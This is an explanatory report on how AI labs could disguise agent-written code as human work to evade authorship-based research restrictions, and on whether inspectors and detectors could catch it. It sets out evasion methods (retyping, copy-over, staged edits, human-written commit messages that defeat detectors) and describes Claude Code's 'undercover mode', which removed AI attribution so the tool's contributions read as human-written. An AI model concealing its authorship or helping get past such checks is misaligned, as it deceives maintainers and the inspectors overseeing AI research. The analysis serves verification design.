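# Re-committing agent-written code under human identities to evade AI research restrictions

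## Research restrictions that depend on who wrote the code

Re-committing means entering code that an AI agent wrote into a software repository as the work of a named person. It would matter most under an authorship-based restriction, a rule that permits certain AI research by people but limits or bans the same research by AI agents. A laboratory under such a rule could run its agents anyway and put employees' names on the results. No government is known to have adopted such a rule, so there are no confirmed violations to examine. The evidence has to come from draft agreements, studies of how inspectors might verify them, and fields such as open-source software and education, where people already have to work out whether a machine wrote what a person submitted.

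### Commits and recorded authors

An agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, edits files, runs tests and revises its changes with little human input. It works in the same place as the human engineers: the repository, which holds a project's files together with the history of changes to them. Most software teams keep that history with a version-control program called Git. Its basic unit is the commit, a saved set of changes with a message and a recorded author. An invented one might look like this:

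```
commit 4f1c9ae
Author: Maria Okafor <m.okafor@lab.example>
Date:   Tue Oct 13 16:42:08 2026

    Lower learning rate after warm-up

-   lr = 3e-4
+   lr = 1e-4
```

The line with the minus sign is the old code, and the line with the plus sign replaces it. The learning rate sets how large a step a model takes at each point in its training. The string at the top is an identifier that Git computes from the commit's contents, including the author line, so any later change to the record produces a different identifier. This protects the record against tampering, but it doesn't show that the author line was true, because Git takes the name from the settings of the computer that makes the commit.

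Companies can add checks, such as hosting service logs that record which account uploaded the commit, and cryptographic signatures that show somebody holding Okafor's key approved it. An inspector still cannot tell from either one whether Okafor thought of the change or received it from an agent.

Engineers usually develop a change on a branch, a parallel copy of the code where unfinished work doesn't affect anyone else, and merge it into the main version after a colleague has reviewed it. Some agents mark their commits, for example with a bot account in the author field or a "Co-Authored-By" line in the commit message. Without such a mark, the author line of an agent's commit looks the same as a person's.

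### How much of the code AI writes, and why some people want a limit

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May, and its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Google's share is probably much higher now. Each company counts its code by its own method, so the figures are not comparable.

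The share of code that agents write is also different from the share of research they lead. Anthropic's figure for research is much lower, with its model leading 26 percent of internal research and development tasks by August 2026. The National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* repeats this number without naming the company. Still, where agents already write most of the merged code, a rule against agent-written research would conflict with how people ordinarily work. They would be strongly tempted to evade it, and an inspector would find plenty of legitimate agent code around any illegitimate piece.

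The case for a limit starts from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that do the same. Anthropic itself writes that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control over AI systems. One reason is that agents work faster than people, and if they also choose the next experiment, their human supervisors may not understand a model before its successor is running. Errors may also compound. The National Law Review reports that one laboratory has cautioned that misaligned behaviour in today's models could become more frequent and harder to understand with each generation. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued more generally in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities should advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up.

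It is still unclear how close any of this is. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* cites an Anthropic project in which the company's models proposed and tested hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety. The models achieved a 97% performance improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers with a similar budget of five to seven days. The gap is striking, but the test covered only one problem and two people, and Anthropic ran it. According to the same essay, the evidence is less clear for research taste (judging which ideas deserve an experiment) than for engineering.

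### Talks, bills and drafts up to December 2026

By the start of December 2026 there was no public sign of an intergovernmental agreement, a draft of one, or official talks about limiting AI research according to who performs it. The United States and China are talking about other things. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they agreed in September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a way for the two countries to notify each other of dangerous incidents, not comprehensive governance.

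Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this. Trump's position is unclear. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", while Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* relays a report that he said both leaders want regulations. The military understanding depends on whether a human or a machine acted, as an authorship-based restriction would, but it does not restrict research.

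Pressure for limits on research comes mostly from outside governments. In *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, responds to a joint statement by heads of state on controlling frontier models with a more specific demand for immediate limits on the use of recursive self-improvement. During the UN General Assembly, three civil-society groups made a similar request in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026).

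US Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a separate bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until federal rules are in place.

On 30 November, Amodei proposed speed limits instead of a ban. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes them among five principles for US legislation, with the aim of preventing full recursive self-improvement. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that the waits under discussion would last 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a powerful new model to develop its successors. It also quotes Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI,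 who thinks such waits are too short to stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that wants to halt the development of artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), has written a full draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of AI training and prohibit certain research.

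### Rules about content, rules about inputs, rules about authors

That draft's research prohibition is a content rule. It covers work that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine the agreement's verification, regardless of who does it. The draft's training caps are an input rule, based on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps of a training run. Runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be illegal, runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

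Input rules can also apply to agents. Examples include a limit on how many hours an agent may run unattended and Amodei's waiting period, because it governs which model a company may use. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives further examples, such as proving that a set of chips only runs existing models and does not train new ones. Amodo builds verification hardware, so it has an interest in the demand for it.

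An authorship-based restriction depends on who wrote the code, so it can apply to one piece of code and not to an identical one.

Suppose a laboratory's agents spend a weekend testing sixty variants of a training method, and one variant trains a model with a fifth less compute. The result is 300 lines of code, which Maria Okafor commits under her own name. If the agreement bans research into more efficient training, her name makes no difference, because a reviewer who reads the code will find a new training method. If the agreement caps agent hours, her name again makes no difference, because the laboratory used the hours before she committed the code. But if the agreement allows people to do this research and forbids agents to do it, a reviewer who relies on the author line will conclude that Okafor wrote the code and that the work was allowed.

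Falsely naming a human as the author directly defeats only the authorship-based restriction, but it can help indirectly with evading the others. An inspector who sees more output than the permitted agent hours would explain may accept that the engineers were unusually productive, and a commit history full of human names supports that explanation. This indirect help matters only if some agent use goes unmetered.

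One reason to choose a restriction based on authorship, even though it is weaker than a content rule, is that it doesn't require a boundary between permitted and forbidden research. That boundary is hard to draw because nobody can reliably predict what a given result will lead to. An authorship-based restriction would let human safety research and product work continue, while holding progress to something like the speed of human researchers. Compute caps alone don't hold progress to that speed, because a great deal of research fits under any cap aimed at large training runs. Peter Barnett of MIRI estimated in 2025 that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power to develop than eight Nvidia H100 chips supply.

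A restriction's category can also depend on how it is enforced. A treaty ban on "autonomous AI R&D", for example, would be an input rule if inspectors enforced it by metering agents, but an authorship-based restriction if they checked the repository to see who wrote what. In the second case, violators would have a reason to re-commit agent-written code under human identities.

### Scher's catalogue of verification mechanisms

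*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a June 2026 workshop paper by Aaron Scher, also of MIRI, is the broadest survey of how inspectors might check compliance with such restrictions. It treats the question of which research an agreement would ban as out of scope, and it does not propose a restriction based on authorship. Such a restriction is one of several possible designs, and applying Scher's mechanisms to it takes some extra argument.

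Scher considers three types of violator: covert state projects, which are skilled at security and perhaps unknown to the inspectors; established organisations such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which are known to the inspectors and generally law-abiding; and rogue academics and other researchers with few resources, who would make slow progress if any. Re-committing makes sense mainly for the established organisations, because inspectors monitor them and they have to account for their code. A covert project shows its repository to nobody, so it doesn't need false authors. But Scher assumes that established organisations mostly obey the law, and one that re-commits agent code on any scale has decided not to, possibly with its government's encouragement.

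The catalogue lists 28 mechanisms and sorts them by target. Eight, including whistleblower channels, interviews and international search warrants, are for finding covert projects. Twelve apply to declared high-risk organisations, five to the use of declared chips (such as monitoring model inputs and outputs), and three to keeping dangerous models, algorithms and data from spreading. Scher ranks the mechanisms in each group by informally weighing cost against benefit, and marks five of the 28 as useful but not verification in the usual sense.

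Most of the measures relevant to re-committing are among the twelve for declared organisations. At the top is AI-assisted code review, in which an AI system screens all of a laboratory's code, experiment logs and research documents, and reports only findings relevant to compliance. As Scher describes it, the reviewer examines the code's content to determine whether it implements a novel training algorithm. Under a restriction based on authorship, the reviewer would instead have to determine where the code came from, which the code itself may not show.

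Recordkeeping has a similar gap. An agreement might require a laboratory to keep a cryptographically signed ledger of all the software it writes, for later audit. The ledger would establish what entered the repository and when, but if an agent's code was committed under a human's name, the ledger would list the human as the author.

Two cheaper mechanisms fit better. Under pre-registration, researchers file their plans with the inspectors before they start. Scher argues that this removes excuses, because if a laboratory does unregistered work, either the authorities made a classification error or the laboratory deliberately bypassed the process. Inspectors could also compare a re-committing laboratory's code with the dated human plan it had filed. Under compliance attestations, five or more employees from different divisions would periodically sign a statement that no restricted research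 is going on. These are modeled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law that makes chief executives certify financial reports under threat of criminal penalties. Scher expects attestations to be ineffective against a highly competent adversary, but they would make a false author line part of a lie that particular people have signed, rather than just sloppy bookkeeping.

The remaining checks on people are embedded auditors, employee-monitoring software and controlled workplaces. Scher thinks automated methods are the most promising for declared organisations, especially code review and monitoring what models are doing.

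### Whole-lab inspection

Two months later, a guest commentary on the site AI Frontiers, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), took a much more confident position. It answers the objection that a slowdown must wait for tamper-proof monitoring hardware. It proposes whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They would have broad physical access and read-only access to company communications, worklogs, code repositories and records of compute use. They could also question employees and direct AI systems to search the records for violations. The commentary compares what inspectors could see to what a company's chief information security officer sees, though inspectors could not operate anything.

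According to the commentary, low-technology access of this sort is enough. Companies already keep the logs, so inspectors only need permission to read them. They should then be able to verify "fine-grained restrictions on AI development", including bans on autonomous AI research. The commentary addresses concerns about trade secrets by arguing that states can already steal them, and concerns about hidden projects by arguing that chip production is concentrated enough for the chips to be counted. It cites as precedent the American and Russian inspectors who visited each other's bases for more than two decades and counted warheads by hand.

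The precedent is weaker for authorship than for training runs. An inspector can see a warhead, and a large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, but an inspector has to reconstruct who wrote 300 lines of code from records that the inspected company produced. The commentary's own measures against autonomous research mostly avoid this problem because they are input rules: auditing the jobs that use the most compute, limiting how long agents may work alone, monitoring how much compute goes to running models internally, and stopping agents from launching training runs. If inspectors could enforce all of these, they would have little need to check the authorship of commits.

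Nobody has tried whole-lab inspection between rival states. The closest existing practice is the use of embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access, and Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with some. Because Anthropic volunteered to host them, their work is a poor test of what inspectors could find in a lab that was hiding something.

Scher is more guarded, concluding that "we remain uncertain about how easy it will be for countries to verify restrictions". Scher is hopeful partly because few people can push the frontier, plausibly thousands or tens of thousands, and partly because criminal law might deter enough research to cut effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, though Scher calls this estimate speculative. Secret data centres could make verification harder, and so could AI systems, which are easy to copy, harder to detect than people, and may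 do most of the research by the time an agreement takes effect.

Part of the disagreement comes from scope. Scher has to account for small experiments and undeclared projects, whereas the commentary is mainly about large training runs inside companies that have let inspectors in. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an earlier and larger study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, including Scher, falls between them. They found that states could probably verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, though some agreements would first need major investment in verification infrastructure. They were most optimistic about AI development in data centres, which they think could be verified within a few years given serious effort.

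The optimists therefore have a fair case for declared laboratories when the rule concerns compute or the subject of the research, but they have not yet made one for restrictions based on authorship. Together, Scher's 28 mechanisms and the whole-lab proposal would give inspectors access to the repository, the logs and the people, but neither work describes a check meant to establish who wrote a particular commit.

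## What counts as re-committing agent code under a human name

AI-written code often ends up under people's names, mostly for ordinary reasons. It counts as re-committing only if an agent produced the substance of the code, the record names a person as the author without disclosing the agent, and the purpose is to make restricted work appear permitted.

The substance of the code is the part that makes it relevant to the restriction. In Maria Okafor's 300 lines, it is the training method, which cuts compute by a fifth. Writing the variable names, the comments and the function that saves results to a file would not make her the author of that method.

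The purpose can belong to the laboratory's leadership rather than to Okafor. Her manager might tell her to leave agents out of commit messages because mentioning them clutters the history, and she might believe this, when the leadership actually wants to hide the agents' work from inspectors. The laboratory would then be re-committing code through her, even though she thought she was following a style guide.

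### Removing one condition at a time

Suppose a colleague wrote the code without an agent and Okafor committed it as her own. The author line is false and the colleague has reason to complain, but the laboratory has not broken an authorship-based restriction, because the restriction lets people do this work. An inspector who attributed the code to an agent would be accusing the laboratory falsely, which could be a serious mistake between rival states.

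If an agent wrote the code and the commit carries an agent signature, such as a "Co-Authored-By" line, then either the agreement allowed the work or the laboratory broke the agreement openly. To hide the work without falsifying authorship, the laboratory would have to keep the code out of the inspected repository, as a covert project does.

If only the purpose of evading a restriction is missing, the commit is ordinary unsigned AI use. This is the hardest case for an inspector, because a commit left unsigned out of habit can be identical to one left unsigned to deceive. Every real case available so far is of this kind, since nobody has yet had a restriction to evade.

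### Ordinary unsigned use

An agent's signature on a commit depends on tool settings that people can change. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, lets users replace its attribution line with any text, as Horikawa, Li and colleagues report in *Agent or Human?* (2026). Cursor, another coding tool, lets users and company administrators turn its line off. In Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code, the default for adding Copilot as a co-author changed in three consecutive releases. Two engineers could therefore use the same agent in the same way and leave different records because only one had installed an update.

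The account that submits the code is no more reliable. Some agents submit work through their own bot accounts, but developers also run agents on their own computers and submit the results themselves. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) measured part of this using AIDev, a dataset of GitHub pull requests, which are proposals to merge a branch into a project's main version. Of the 6,618 pull requests that AIDev labels as human because of who submitted them, 334 (5.0%) contained explicit agent identifiers, such as a "Generated with" line or a link to an agent session. The count excludes generic "Co-authored-by" and "Signed-off-by" lines, which programmers used long before agents. Including them would have roughly tripled the figure.

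The developers behind the 334 pull requests in the 5.0% had left the identifiers in, so anyone who read the text could see that an agent had helped. The figure therefore doesn't measure concealment. It shows that human accounts are unreliable evidence of human authorship, and it is a minimum because it excludes pull requests with no identifier.

In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for coding agents. They distinguish four types: those that commit through a central bot account, those that leave text in commit messages, those that add a tag to the developer's name, and "silent" agents that leave almost nothing except a configuration file. Searching for both bot accounts and message text, they found 850,157 Claude Code commits in data up to autumn 2025. Searching for the bot account alone would have found 28,154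 of them, or 3.3%.

The search found no commits attributable to some agents, including Cursor, whose configuration file appeared in 28,909 projects in the December 2024 data. The file shows that somebody set Cursor up, but not that Cursor wrote any particular commit, so the number of Cursor commits is unknown.

All of this evidence comes from public repositories, and a frontier laboratory may have different practices. It might require signatures for its own records, or consider them pointless when agents write most of the code. Unless the agreement or the laboratory's own policy required signatures, an inspector could infer very little from a missing one.

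### Retyping, copy-over and staged edits

Re-committing can take at least three forms. All of them put a person's name in the author field, but they differ in how the agent's code gets into the repository.

| Form | What happens | What changes in the record | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retyping | A person types out code that an agent has written | Any record of typing shows a real person entering the code at a human pace | The design, and usually most of the wording |
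| Copy-over | A person places finished agent code in a fresh branch under their own account | The agent's earlier commits, with its false starts and corrections, are missing from the new branch | The text of the code, including the agent's comments |
| Staged edits | A person enters finished agent code as a series of changes that resemble human development | The history contains intermediate versions that nobody wrote on the way to a solution | The final text, which can match the agent's exactly |

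Copy-over leaves the most visible gap, because a complete piece of work arrives with no record of its development. But a lot of honest work looks the same, because many teams squash their branches, combining all of a branch's commits into one when they merge it. A human engineer's three weeks of work may then appear in the main version as a single large commit. An inspector would need to compare the commit with the team's usual commits.

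Staged edits fill that gap with a false history, so the record now has the wrong order of events as well as the wrong author.

Retyping differs from both because the person did type the code. They also had to look at every line and may have understood some of it, which matters if an inspector later asks them to explain it.

None of the three alters what happened before the code reached the repository. The agent still ran on somebody's chips, and if the laboratory kept an inference log (a timestamped record of a model's prompts and outputs), the log still contains the run. The laboratory could falsify or withhold that log, but this would be a separate act of concealment.

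### The open-tv dispute

A repository may not contain enough evidence to show whether an agent wrote the code. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request that the maintainer of open-tv, an open-source media player, closed as likely AI-generated. It changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, and its commits carried no agent signature. The contributor said they had used AI tools only for autocompletion. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but their agreement is not independent evidence, and Horikawa and colleagues write that the available evidence doesn't establish which account is correct.

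Autocompletion suggests the next few words or lines while a person types, and the person decides whether to accept them and what to write next. An agent takes a task and edits the files itself. If the contributor's account is right, no agent produced the substance of the change. If the maintainer is right, an agent did, and the contributor gave a false account of how the change was made. Even then, this would not count as re-committing, because open-tv is a media player and no restriction on AI research applied to the work.

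The size of the change makes the maintainer's suspicion reasonable but doesn't prove it, since a person can work on a private copy for months and submit everything at once. The line between the two kinds of tool is also not always clear. Someone who accepts one suggestion after another may type very little of the resulting file, even though they approved every step. A restriction on agents would have to specify whether such a file is a person's work. Otherwise, an obvious defence would be to claim to have used only autocompletion, and sometimes the claim would be true.

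### Claude Code's undercover mode

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code in a routine update. A company spokesperson confirmed the leak, blamed human error in packaging the release, and said it was not a security breach (Axios, *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*). Developers copied the files within hours and began to read them.

Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* describes a feature called "undercover mode", which removes Anthropic-specific names, including "Claude Code", when the tool works on public repositories. The result looks as though a person wrote all of it.

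The stated purpose was to protect internal names. According to a source-file comment quoted by Tenki, a company that sells an AI code reviewer, the feature "guards against model codename leaks". Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* likewise describes it as a way to stop internal information from leaking when Anthropic's staff contribute to public projects. *Inside Claude Code* suggests that it may also have let Anthropic test advanced models, or work with unannounced partners, without revealing that it was doing so. According to Tenki, the feature was removed from the versions that outside customers received.

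Alex Kim, an independent developer who published an analysis on the day of the leak, accepted that hiding codenames was reasonable but objected that "having the AI actively pretend to be human is a different thing". Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak* reports that the instructions prohibited "Co-Authored-By" lines and required the tool to write commit messages as a human developer would. It also reports that other programmers replied that the file was mostly about codenames.

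Kim's objection seems right about attribution. A line crediting "Claude" would not have revealed a codename, so protecting codenames doesn't explain why the feature removed every mention of AI. Anthropic may have had another reason, but it did not respond when Scientific American asked for comment.

Undercover mode does not count as re-committing, because there was no authorship-based restriction to evade. It did meet the conditions about substance and attribution when an agent wrote the substance of a contribution and an employee's name went on it. The feature also applied to public repositories, whereas a laboratory evading an agreement would mainly need to disguise work in its private ones.

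The *llm policies* of Jellyfin, an open-source media project, prohibit language model output in pull request descriptions and comments. An employee who used undercover mode to write a Jellyfin pull request description would have violated this policy, and the volunteers reviewing it would have had trouble noticing.

The leak is still relevant to inspection because it shows that an agent developer can make the tool remove attribution automatically, so nobody has to decide to leave the agent out of each commit. If a laboratory did this under a restriction, most of its engineers might never have made a false statement, and an inspector who interviewed them would hear honest answers about a setting they had not chosen.

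### Half-rewritten code

Suppose Okafor rewrites 150 of the agent's 300 lines before committing the file under her own name. Whether the agent still produced the substance depends on which lines she changed. If she rewrote only the logging, configuration and variable names, the training method is still the agent's. The substance is hers if she found that the method failed on larger models and replaced it with her own, even though half the file is unchanged.

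Editing agent code is normal. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 45.1% of merged Claude Code pull requests had further changes, including bug fixes and edits to fit the project's conventions. They cite another in which people guided agents and enforced conventions more often than they edited the code directly. A good deal of human involvement therefore leaves the agent's main idea unchanged, although neither study measured who supplied that idea.

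An agreement could avoid the question by counting code as an agent's only if at least a set share of its lines, say half, remain as the agent wrote them. Inspectors could apply this threshold consistently if they had the agent's original to compare with, but a laboratory could get under it by rewriting lines that don't matter. A standard based on substance would fit the restriction's purpose better, though two competent reviewers may disagree about the same file. An agreement would probably need both, using the share of lines to choose which files reviewers examine for substance.

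Mixed authorship is also a problem for honest laboratories. If Okafor replaces the method and signs the commit as her own, she may have complied fully even though an agent wrote much of the text. A dated draft of her own version would help her show what she changed.

### A design implemented from memory

In a harder case, Okafor reads the agent's report on Friday, closes it, and writes the code herself on Monday without copying any lines. The author line is true in the narrow sense that she typed the code.

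The method still came from the agent, which tried sixty variants to find it. If the report was detailed enough to determine what the code had to do, Okafor wrote her own version of the agent's work, so her commit can count as re-committing even though it fits none of the three forms. If the report gave only a general idea, such as varying the learning rate by layer, and she had to work out how to do it and test whether it helped, the substance of the code is mostly hers.

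One reasonable objection to including this case is that engineers have always implemented designs from other people's papers, and we still say the engineers wrote the code. If using an agent's ideas counted as re-committing its code, an engineer who had read the agent's output could never safely work on that problem again. The objection is strong when the agent only made a suggestion that a colleague might have made, but weaker when the agent also ran the sixty experiments, because the restriction was meant to stop those experiments, and human researchers would have had to spend their own time running them.

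The distinction may not matter much to an inspector, though. If agents were forbidden to do the research, the laboratory broke the rule when it let the agent run the experiments, before Okafor wrote anything. The inspector then needs to find out what ran on the chips, and Okafor's commit matters mainly as part of the cover story.

### What an inspector can see

An inspector with access to the repository can check the attribution condition directly by seeing whether the commit names a person and whether it carries an agent signature.

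An inspector usually has to infer whether an agent produced the substance. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that detectors can help decide which commits to review first but cannot establish who wrote them. A complete inference log comes closest to direct observation, because it might contain the same 300 lines, generated an hour before Okafor committed them. The inspector would still have to judge whether her later changes replaced the method, and in the case of the remembered design, the log would contain no matching text.

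Inspectors always have to infer purpose. If a laboratory switched off its agents' signatures in the week the agreement took effect, and only for the teams whose work it covered, that would be strong circumstantial evidence of intent to evade the agreement. A manager's message explaining the change would be stronger evidence. A switch made two years earlier for the whole company would suggest very little. Even good documents may leave room for disagreement. The source code of undercover mode became public with a comment giving its purpose, and programmers still disagreed about what it was for.

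The drafters of an agreement could make purpose irrelevant by requiring a signature on every agent commit. A missing signature on agent code would then be a violation, and a laboratory could no longer excuse it by saying that its tools omit signatures by default. For open-source maintainers who need to know what agents wrote, Horikawa and colleagues similarly recommend a mandatory disclosure line that the project's automatic tests check for. Some honest engineers would violate the signature requirement when a tool changed its defaults or a merge dropped the signature, so the agreement would need a way to correct mistakes. The requirement also would not help the inspector show that an agent wrote the code.

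## What the committed code and messages still show

An inspector who finds no agent signature on a commit can still examine the code, the commit message, and the size and shape of the change. Researchers can test how much these reveal by using public projects, where signatures are optional but enough developers leave them on to supply commits whose author is known. They can hide the signatures, train a detector on some of the commits, and check whether it recognises the agents in the rest.

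Horikawa and colleagues did this for individual commits in October 2026, using 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 GitHub repositories. About 170,000 carried the signature of one of five agents: Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google Jules. Claude Code signed 141,034 of them, so the results are largely about one tool. The remaining commits count as human, meaning only that they had no recognised agent signature and did not come from a known bot. These commits span three periods: 2020–21, before language-model assistants; 2023–24, when assistants were available but agents were rare; and June 2025 to August 2026, when agents were widely used.

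The researchers then deleted every line that credited an agent, linked to an agent's website or came from a vendor's template, and replaced the remaining tool names with a placeholder. They trained the detectors on some repositories and tested them on others, so that a detector could not succeed by learning patterns specific to one project. The main test covered 2,704,768 commits from the most recent period, and agents had signed 5.9% of them.

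The best detector on this test used TF-IDF, which gives a word or symbol more weight the more often it occurs in one commit and the rarer it is in others. Its ROC AUC was 0.859, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen agent commit higher than a randomly chosen human commit about 86% of the time. A second detector used XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, on 32 measurements of things such as message length, file types and code style. Its AUC was 0.792.

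These scores only rank commits, so flagging any of them requires a cut-off, which the researchers chose on separate data before the test. At that cut-off, the TF-IDF detector found 49.7% of the agent commits (its recall) with a precision of 0.332, meaning about two in three flagged commits were human. Checking only the most suspicious commits doesn't fix the low precision. The 1% that XGBoost scored highest had a precision of 0.316 and contained about one in twenty of the agent commits.

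The researchers also tested a general-purpose language model, OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, by giving it 16 labelled examples and asking it to score 4,000 commits, half of them by agents. Its AUC was 0.802, against 0.783 for XGBoost on the same sample, a difference within the margin of error. This suggests that the AI-assisted code review at the top of Scher's list might be very good at recognising a new training method but no better than a fairly simple statistical tool at telling whether an agent wrote the code.

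### Most of the signal is in the message

Horikawa and colleagues also ran the TF-IDF detector on the commit message alone and on the diff (the lines a commit adds and removes) alone.

| What the detector reads | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message and diff | 0.859 | 0.332 | 0.497 |
| Message only | 0.859 | 0.320 | 0.534 |
| Diff only | 0.716 | 0.146 | 0.388 |

Adding the code to the message barely improves detection, mainly because agents write long messages. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code message has 73 words and the median human message has 10. Removing the message features from XGBoost lowered its AUC from 0.792 to 0.645. A much simpler detector that used only the numbers of message words, changed lines and changed files reached 0.789.

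This makes re-committed code harder for an inspector to detect, because a person who commits code under her own name will normally write the message too. When Maria Okafor writes "Lower learning rate after warm-up" for a change an agent suggested, nothing in the message comes from the agent. The detector then has only the diff, and the relevant AUC is at most 0.716. This can happen even if she knows nothing about detectors.

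Even 0.716 probably overstates how identifiable the code is, since some of it comes from agents making larger changes. The researchers checked this by comparing agent commits with human commits from the same repository, language and month, with similar message lengths and numbers of changed lines and files. On these matched pairs, the AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.786 to 0.543 with XGBoost, and from 0.860 to 0.600 with TF-IDF. From the diff alone, the TF-IDF detector scored 0.533, where 0.5 is guessing. Copilot was easier to recognise with the message included, at 0.692 and 0.737, but almost as hard as Claude Code from the diff alone.

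The size of a commit is still some evidence of who wrote it. If an engineer who usually changes 40 lines at a time commits 3,000, an inspector can reasonably ask why, and can separately ask how much code one person could plausibly produce. But size is little evidence of authorship in a team that squashes its branches, because squashing combines many small commits into one large one.

### What a flag is worth

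Precision depends on how common agent commits are as well as on how good the detector is. In 10,000 commits with the study's share of agent commits, agents wrote 590 and people wrote 9,410. With a recall of 0.497, the detector catches about 293 of the 590. With a precision of 0.332, those 293 are about a third of everything it flags, so it also wrongly flags about 590 human commits, or about 6.3% of them. (The match with the number of agent commits is a coincidence.)

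If those two error rates stay fixed while the share of agent commits changes, the precision is

precision = (s × r) / (s × r + (1 − s) × f)

where *s* is the agent share, *r* is the recall and *f* is the fraction of human commits wrongly flagged. The table applies this to 10,000 commits. The last column repeats the calculation with the error rates of the detector that reads only the diff, which catches 38.8% of agent commits and wrongly flags about 14% of human ones.

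| Agent share | Agent commits flagged | Human commits flagged | Precision | Precision from the diff only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 621 | 7% | 3% |
| 5.9% | 293 | 590 | 33% | 15% |
| 50% | 2,485 | 313 | 89% | 73% |

How far an inspector can trust a flag depends on the share of agent-written commits among those that name a person, disclose no agent and fall under the restriction. If the laboratory complies with the agreement, this share is close to zero and nearly every flag is a false accusation, but if agents do most of its restricted research, the share could be above half and most flags would be right. The inspector's confidence in a flag therefore depends heavily on what they already believed about the laboratory's compliance, which is the question in dispute. A government defending its laboratory would be quick to raise this objection.

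Re-committing would push the error rates above those in the first four columns, because the person's own message replaces the agent's. The last column is a better guide, but it may still understate the error rates because it comes from code that agents committed openly and nobody had edited to look like a person's.

Some of the commits that Horikawa and colleagues count as human must be unsigned agent work, so some of the flags they count as false may be correct. They say the direction of the resulting error is unknown, and they plan to inspect the highest-scoring human commits by hand.

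A weak detector is more useful when an inspector applies it to many commits from one person. Suppose Okafor made 100 commits last quarter. At the diff-only error rates, about 14 would be flagged if she wrote all of them and about 39 if an agent did, a gap that is unlikely to be chance. *Git Blame Who?* (Dauber, Caliskan and colleagues, 2017) found that pooling also helps with the related problem of naming an unknown programmer. Its method picked the right person out of 106 about 73% of the time from one small fragment of code, and 99% of the time when it had enough fragments from the same account.

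The arithmetic for Okafor assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent, which they probably aren't. If she likes long functions and many comments, the detector may wrongly flag her work repeatedly, and 39 flags would show only that she has an unusual style. An inspector would want to know how often the detector flagged her before the agreement, or flags colleagues doing similar work. Pooling also works less well if she re-commits agent code only occasionally.

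### Why the fingerprinting studies look better

Two earlier studies of the same kind of evidence report much higher numbers. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) analysed 33,580 pull requests from five agents (the same as above, but with OpenAI's Codex in place of Google Jules). An XGBoost model with 41 features classified each one by agent with an F1 score of 97.2%. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are.

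This January study doesn't show whether an inspector could recognise agent work, because every pull request in it came from an agent. The model only had to distinguish agents such as Codex and Copilot from each other, not from a human such as Okafor. The paper also describes no step for removing signatures, which affected at least one of its conclusions. Multi-line commit messages were the strongest mark of Codex, and the paper interprets this as evidence that Codex writes more detailed messages than the other agents.

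Ghaleb's later study, AgenTag, found the reverse, with Codex writing some of the shortest messages, at a median of 35 characters. Codex had differed from Copilot and Devin partly because those two add credit lines, which turn a one-line message into a multi-line one. With the credit lines, 84% of Devin's commit messages had more than one line, compared with 28% without them. For Copilot, the figures were 55% and 2%.

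AgenTag, from August, is more relevant because it removes the signatures and includes human pull requests. Its F1 for separating agents from people was 0.89 when the model could use everything, 0.85 from the title and description alone, and 0.65 from the code alone. The October study found the same pattern using a different unit of work and a different method. Some of the 0.89 may reflect differences between projects, since the human pull requests came from more popular repositories. When Ghaleb tested the text-only model on unseen repositories that contained both kinds of author, it scored 0.81.

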